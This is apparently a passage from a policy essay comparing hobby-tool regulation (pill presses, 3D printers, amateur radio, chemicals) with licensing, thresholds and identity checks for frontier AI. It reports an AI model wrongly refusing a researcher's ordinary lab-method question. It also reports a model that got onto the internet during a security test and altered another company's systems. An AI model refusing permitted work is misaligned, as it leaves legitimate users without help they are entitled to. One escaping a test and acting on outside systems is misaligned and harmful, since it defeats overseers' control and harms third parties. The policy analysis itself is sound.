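| Gun-making machines, California | Seller, owner and user | Purpose | Any general machine for other work; hand tools for guns | None for other work | Not established | Not established | Not established |
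| Gun files, New Jersey | Design file | Capability | None without a federal firearms licence | Legal risk | A publisher | Feared for research, not documented | Not established |
| 3D printers, New York and California | Seller | Capability | Keep an old printer, or buy one with a blocker | Price and false alarms, both unknown | None yet | Forecasts only | None yet |
| Frontier AI laws, three US states | Developer | Compute, standing in for capability | No permission needed | None below the threshold | None known | None known | Not established |
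| AI Act, EU | Developer | Compute and range of tasks | Free for research and small models | Paperwork for larger published models | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| AI companies' own checks | User | Capability of the model and the request | An identity check for cyber, usually an institution for biology | Identity documents and wrong refusals | Account holders | Complaints and single accounts | Not established |

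The evidence in the last column is the weakest. Nobody has compared places with and without a rule closely enough to show that the rule reduced harm. The cases are therefore a better guide to how rules treat amateurs than to whether the rules make anyone safer.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Definitions based on what a tool can do usually cover amateurs. The federal wording on capsule machines covers a plastic tray, and New York's printer law covers a school's milling machine. The state laws on frontier AI are the exception, because no amateur could afford enough compute to come near their threshold. Definitions based on a tool's purpose protect amateurs less than one might expect, since Texas's definition of drug-making equipment listed the Erlenmeyer flask.

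Exemptions tend to go to firms, institutions and people who already hold a licence, because officials can easily verify them. Congress avoided the need to verify buyers of chemistry sets by exempting the sets themselves. An AI law could similarly exempt models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone could download them.

Most of the known enforcement is against sellers. eBay paid $59 million over pill presses, but there is no known case of a hobbyist paying a penalty over a capsule tray. Publicity probably exaggerates this pattern, since agencies announce large settlements but not the parcels they stop on the way to buyers. Amateur radio is the exception, where inspectors have pursued individual operators since at least 1914. They can do this because the law regulates the user and a signal can be traced to its sender. AI companies' checks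 are more like radio enforcement, because a company knows which account sent a request and can suspend that account.

Amateurs seem to do best where they have an organisation and the rule mentions them, as in amateur radio. Being mentioned in the rule probably matters more than having an organisation. The chemistry-set exception has protected children for sixty years, even though they have never had an association. American gun owners have some of the best-funded associations of any hobby, yet a Californian still can't legally print a gun without a manufacturer's licence.

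### How far the comparison with AI holds

Capable AI models pose the same basic problem as printers and pill presses. Nearly all their uses are lawful, a dangerous request can look like an ordinary one, and many learners have no employer or university to vouch for them.

A small test from September 2026 shows how this affects even professionals. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biology researcher describes giving several models a question from a colleague, Joshua Quick, about a laboratory method for preparing patient samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, including four leading open-weight models. Quick graded the best two open-weight answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. One of the two 85% answers cost five cents.

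This was one question, marked by the person who wrote it, so it isn't evidence of how often such refusals happen. But it shows that a wrong refusal can reduce safety as well as convenience. The researcher could get a good answer from a model that anyone can run without supervision. A blocked printer job has a similar effect if the owner learns from it to install different software.

Scholars disagree about which dual-use technology AI most resembles. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered chemicals, biology, nuclear technology and cryptography, and found cryptography especially similar. Like AI, encryption software runs on ordinary computers, has no physical form, has many lawful uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The American government's attempts to restrict encryption with export controls went badly, which suggests that similar controls on AI would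 too.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, is warier of the encryption model and matches the analogy to the kind of AI. Nuclear governance may suit systems that need large resources and physical assets that inspectors can monitor, while genetic engineering may be the better guide for AI that is both easy to obtain and very dangerous. This division is sensible, but a single model can move between the groups, since it needs a data centre during training and may run on a student's computer after release.

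Some of these comparisons have limits. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) starts from gun control and the weapons conventions, but points out that they deal with material goods, whereas nobody can reliably control how digital goods spread. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works and finds that critics often object to the analogy because the two fields differ. It concludes that analogies can still inform policy. Comparisons with hobby tools can too, as long as nobody uses them to estimate how dangerous an AI model is.

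#### Copies that nobody can recall

Police can seize a pill press, and a country can ban people from keeping strong acid. An open-weight model is much more like a file for 3D-printing a gun, because copies cost practically nothing and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, nobody can recall them. But someone with a gun file still needs a printer, metal parts and ammunition, while a model can do some of the work itself.

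Some restrictions can still be useful. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to ban open models that fail a safety assessment, and compares the idea with gun bans. He thinks those bans have made people safer, despite opponents' objection that only outlaws will have guns. Most users get open models from a few hosting sites or run them on large companies' servers, and American law can reach both the sites and the companies.

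The pill-press cases support MacCarthy in one respect, because pressure on a few marketplaces very quickly removed a product from ordinary shoppers' view. But the first buyers to leave the market were Amazon shoppers, and a model ban would likewise affect students before criminals. He accepts that offshore sites would remain a problem and proposes working with China to deal with them.

#### Supervision while someone is using the tool

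A company that hosts an AI model can see each request, refuse it, and notice when a series of harmless-looking questions adds up to something worrying, whereas the maker of an ordinary pill press doesn't know what its owner is making. The company can therefore let someone start work and step in later, which a chemical shop can't do once the customer has left.

Amateur radio is the closest precedent, since operators must identify themselves and anyone can listen. Radio amateurs accept this for a hobby they practise in public. People tell AI models about their health, their jobs and their unfinished research, so the same degree of supervision would intrude far more on their privacy.

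#### How bad the worst case could be

A printed gun can kill several people. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as a new biological weapon, could kill many more, and this changes how much inconvenience a rule can justify. As an invented example, suppose that checks on users cost everyone together $20 million a year in time and lost work. The yearly reduction in risk needed to justify them is the cost divided by the harm:

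$20 million ÷ $1 billion = 2%

$20 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002%, or one in 50,000

If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the checks must cut its yearly probability by two percentage points. For a $1 trillion disaster, a cut of 0.002 percentage points is enough.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust calculations like this one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that probabilities of AI disasters are personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude. Another difficulty is that the formula uses the reduction in risk, not the risk itself. If an attacker can download an equally capable open model, checks on a hosted one barely reduce the risk, however terrible the disaster would be.

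### Should the state license frontier AI?

#### The case for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) still makes the most careful argument for licences. It rests on three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer didn't expect and hasn't noticed. Misuse is difficult to prevent once many people are using the model. The model can also spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release. A fine comes after the damage, so a government may need to check the most dangerous models beforehand.

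A licence could apply only to deployment, as with new medicines. Anderljung and colleagues think the state might also have to license development, because before a model is released, someone could steal it and its developer may already be using it internally. They point out that experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for testing, and that most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the US government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. The aircraft rule restricts amateurs less than it seems to, since American hobbyists fly home-built planes under experimental certificates.

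They said licences should cover only the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and in 2023 they thought the systems of the day might not justify the burden. They wanted subsidies to limit smaller developers' costs and warned that regulation can strengthen companies already in the market. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the danger they had in mind is now closer.

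*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes requiring developers to get government approval before training a model, before releasing its weights, and before offering access through a programming interface. It argues that the scheme's procedures would protect developers' rights even if American courts treated models as speech. Courts have already allowed some limits on code they regard as speech. Lawfare describes a 2001 case in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it.

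*AI Model Registries* (2024) considers licences premature for AI because they suit mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work, and AI safety tests were not yet at that stage. It recommends first creating a register of models, since the information could later help officials write a good licence. California's experience with printers supports this order, since its Department of Justice lacked the expertise to certify detection software.

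Federal policy has so far not required licences for AI. President Trump's June 2026 order set up voluntary testing of frontier models and, according to the Hoover Institution, explicitly states that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licences.

#### The fear of concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His argument is strongest for readers who accept their account of how powerful AI could become. It starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, or even a pen, will never do harm. A licensing regime can therefore prevent misuse only by denying the public the full model and offering a restricted service instead.

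But some people inside the licensed companies will still have the full model. If it is extraordinarily powerful, they will have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Other people will try to steal it or get jobs where they can use it. The licensing board will decide who may build the most important technology, so companies will do all they can to influence the board. Howard would regulate risky uses instead, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let defenders everywhere work with open models.

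Other writers share the worry about incumbents. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls a licence an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment", but would keep the standards and the new agency that licensing proposals include. The hobby-tool cases give this worry some support. Large marketplaces could afford to drop pill presses, and California's June draft would have let printer makers tie customers to their own software.

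A 2026 incident weakens one step in Howard's argument. He reasoned that developing a model can't be a harmful activity because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. MacCarthy describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test, because of a contractor's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but a rule about what customers do with a model still wouldn't have covered this incident.

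His confidence in defenders also depends on the subject. Someone who finds a software flaw can fix it and send the fix to millions of computers, but there is no comparably quick remedy for people exposed to a new disease.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but also fears leaving frontier AI to a handful of companies. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. Such a commons could matter more to students than the outcome of the licensing debate, because even with permission to train a large model, they would still need the computers to do it.

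#### Regulating uses and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences as a form of "nonproliferation", their term for policies that try to limit how many people have powerful AI. They argue that such policies can't work for long, because the knowledge is already widespread, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licence requirement. They also think these policies make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw affects everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their staff can study them closely enough for some kinds of safety research.

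They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, says governments could, for example, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, help schools and hospitals find weaknesses in their own networks, and pay people who report security flaws. They argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain a few months at most, and governments should use that time to prepare.

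AI has also been compared with earlier scares about information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. New York's law on gun files changed similarly when legislators added a defence for people who reasonably trust the recipient. In both cases the narrower wording still covered accomplices but not most researchers.

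The controls on explosives chemicals are the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. A German shop's report helped stop an attack in 2015, and it would have been just as useful if the buyer had learned chemistry from an AI model. But the same controls make life difficult for home chemists. Screening DNA orders and tracking laboratory equipment would burden amateur biologists instead of people who use AI. Resilience measures therefore burden hobbyists too, though often different ones than AI licensing would.

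Thompson objects that AI can develop abilities its makers didn't foresee, so a government may have to stop a release before anyone has prepared a defence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, rejects the idea that AI is just a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves admit that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

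The disagreement is partly about how much a few months would help defenders. They could help a great deal with software, since companies can fix many serious flaws in that time. They would help much less against a biological threat if the defence took years to build. This suggests restricting biological abilities more strictly and for longer than cyber ones, which is roughly what AI companies already do.

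### Five designs for AI

#### Size thresholds

A high threshold protects nearly every student and small developer without requiring them to prove anything. Britain's limits on chemical strength do the same for households that use weak peroxide. A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing, but the chemical limits don't, because a 12% solution will be no more dangerous in ten years than it is now.

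*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five developments that weaken rules based on large computing clusters: small models, hidden models, models that users improve with added tools, training spread across many computers, and open weights. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests aiming rules at large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would cover a rich company's small but capable model but miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

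#### A tested personal licence

Under this design, anyone who passed an exam could use a model's more dangerous abilities, whether or not they had an employer. This would help independent researchers and talented teenagers most. *The AI Driver's Licence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an independent international body write licensing standards that governments could adopt. The standards would cover only systems that could seriously threaten society.

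Amateur radio shows that a tested licence can support a large hobby for a century. But the radio exam deals mostly with incompetence, which usually results in a noisy signal that others can hear and trace. An exam can't detect bad intentions. A person planning an attack could study for it like anyone else, and might learn something that helps with the attack.

The radio blog KB6NU argues against replacing the American classes of amateur radio licence with a single one, because the exam would have to be hard and would discourage many people. An AI licence could also come in classes, with holders starting on practice networks and getting more powerful tools as they gained experience. That seems reasonable for cybersecurity if the company also monitors how people use the model. It seems too risky for capabilities that could help someone make biological weapons, because even one undetected misuse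 could do unacceptable harm.

#### Access through schools and laboratories

Institutions can supervise beginners, keep records and discipline people who break the rules. This protects students while they are enrolled and spares the state from vetting each of them. British schools can teach with restricted chemicals on this basis. Similarly, OpenAI's biology programme offers a specialised model to vetted developers and US government partners, according to the company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

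Providing access through institutions leaves out people who learn elsewhere. A British pupil loses access to the chemicals when the school day ends, and an independent researcher has none. Institutions aren't a perfect safeguard either, since attackers in Europe obtained precursors by falsely claiming to be professionals.

Radio clubs, which can hold a station licence and supervise unlicensed visitors, suggest a partial remedy. More amateurs could qualify if AI companies accepted public libraries, security clubs and community laboratories as sponsors. Each sponsor would need someone willing to take responsibility for what its members did, and finding that person would probably be the hardest part.

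#### Identity checks for dangerous abilities only

Most people would never face such a check, because they could use the model for essays, code and homework without one. Those who did would lose some privacy but still have a way to get access that doesn't depend on an employer. Since September 2026 OpenAI's individual cyber programme has also required a physical security key or similar device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

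Recording names is weak protection against misuse on its own. European countries that only registered buyers of precursors found that attackers often gave their real names. OpenAI's separate programme for companies and security practitioners also asks about professional use, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A company that hosts a model can do more than a shop that keeps a register, because it can act on what an identified user does next.

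Mistakes are the main danger for honest users. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying for access to do personal research. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher at once, but OpenAI's rejected the application even though the identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't take the matter further, and the researcher suspected a bug. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but a right to appeal would help people in the researcher's position.

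Open models may shorten the useful life of these checks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

#### A feasibility condition before a mandate starts

Legislators may want to require a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, such as open weights that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. New York and California faced this problem with printers and made their bans depend on evidence that blocking works. A similar condition for AI would protect students from losing access to open models because of a safeguard that doesn't work. It would also give small developers time to learn what they must build.

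Neither printer law sets a maximum rate of false alarms. An AI law should limit both how often a filter misses misuse and how often it wrongly refuses requests, and it should require tests on ordinary coursework. These tests needn't be very large. If a filter refused none of 3,000 randomly chosen biology questions, a tester could be about 95% confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than one in 1,000 such questions.

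Waiting also carries risks. California's ban may never start if a private standards body publishes late, and an AI model could become much more dangerous during a delay of that length. A better clause would name a public body to judge feasibility, give it a deadline, and require basic measures such as incident reporting from the start. Those measures don't depend on an unproven safeguard, and a size threshold would exempt students from them.
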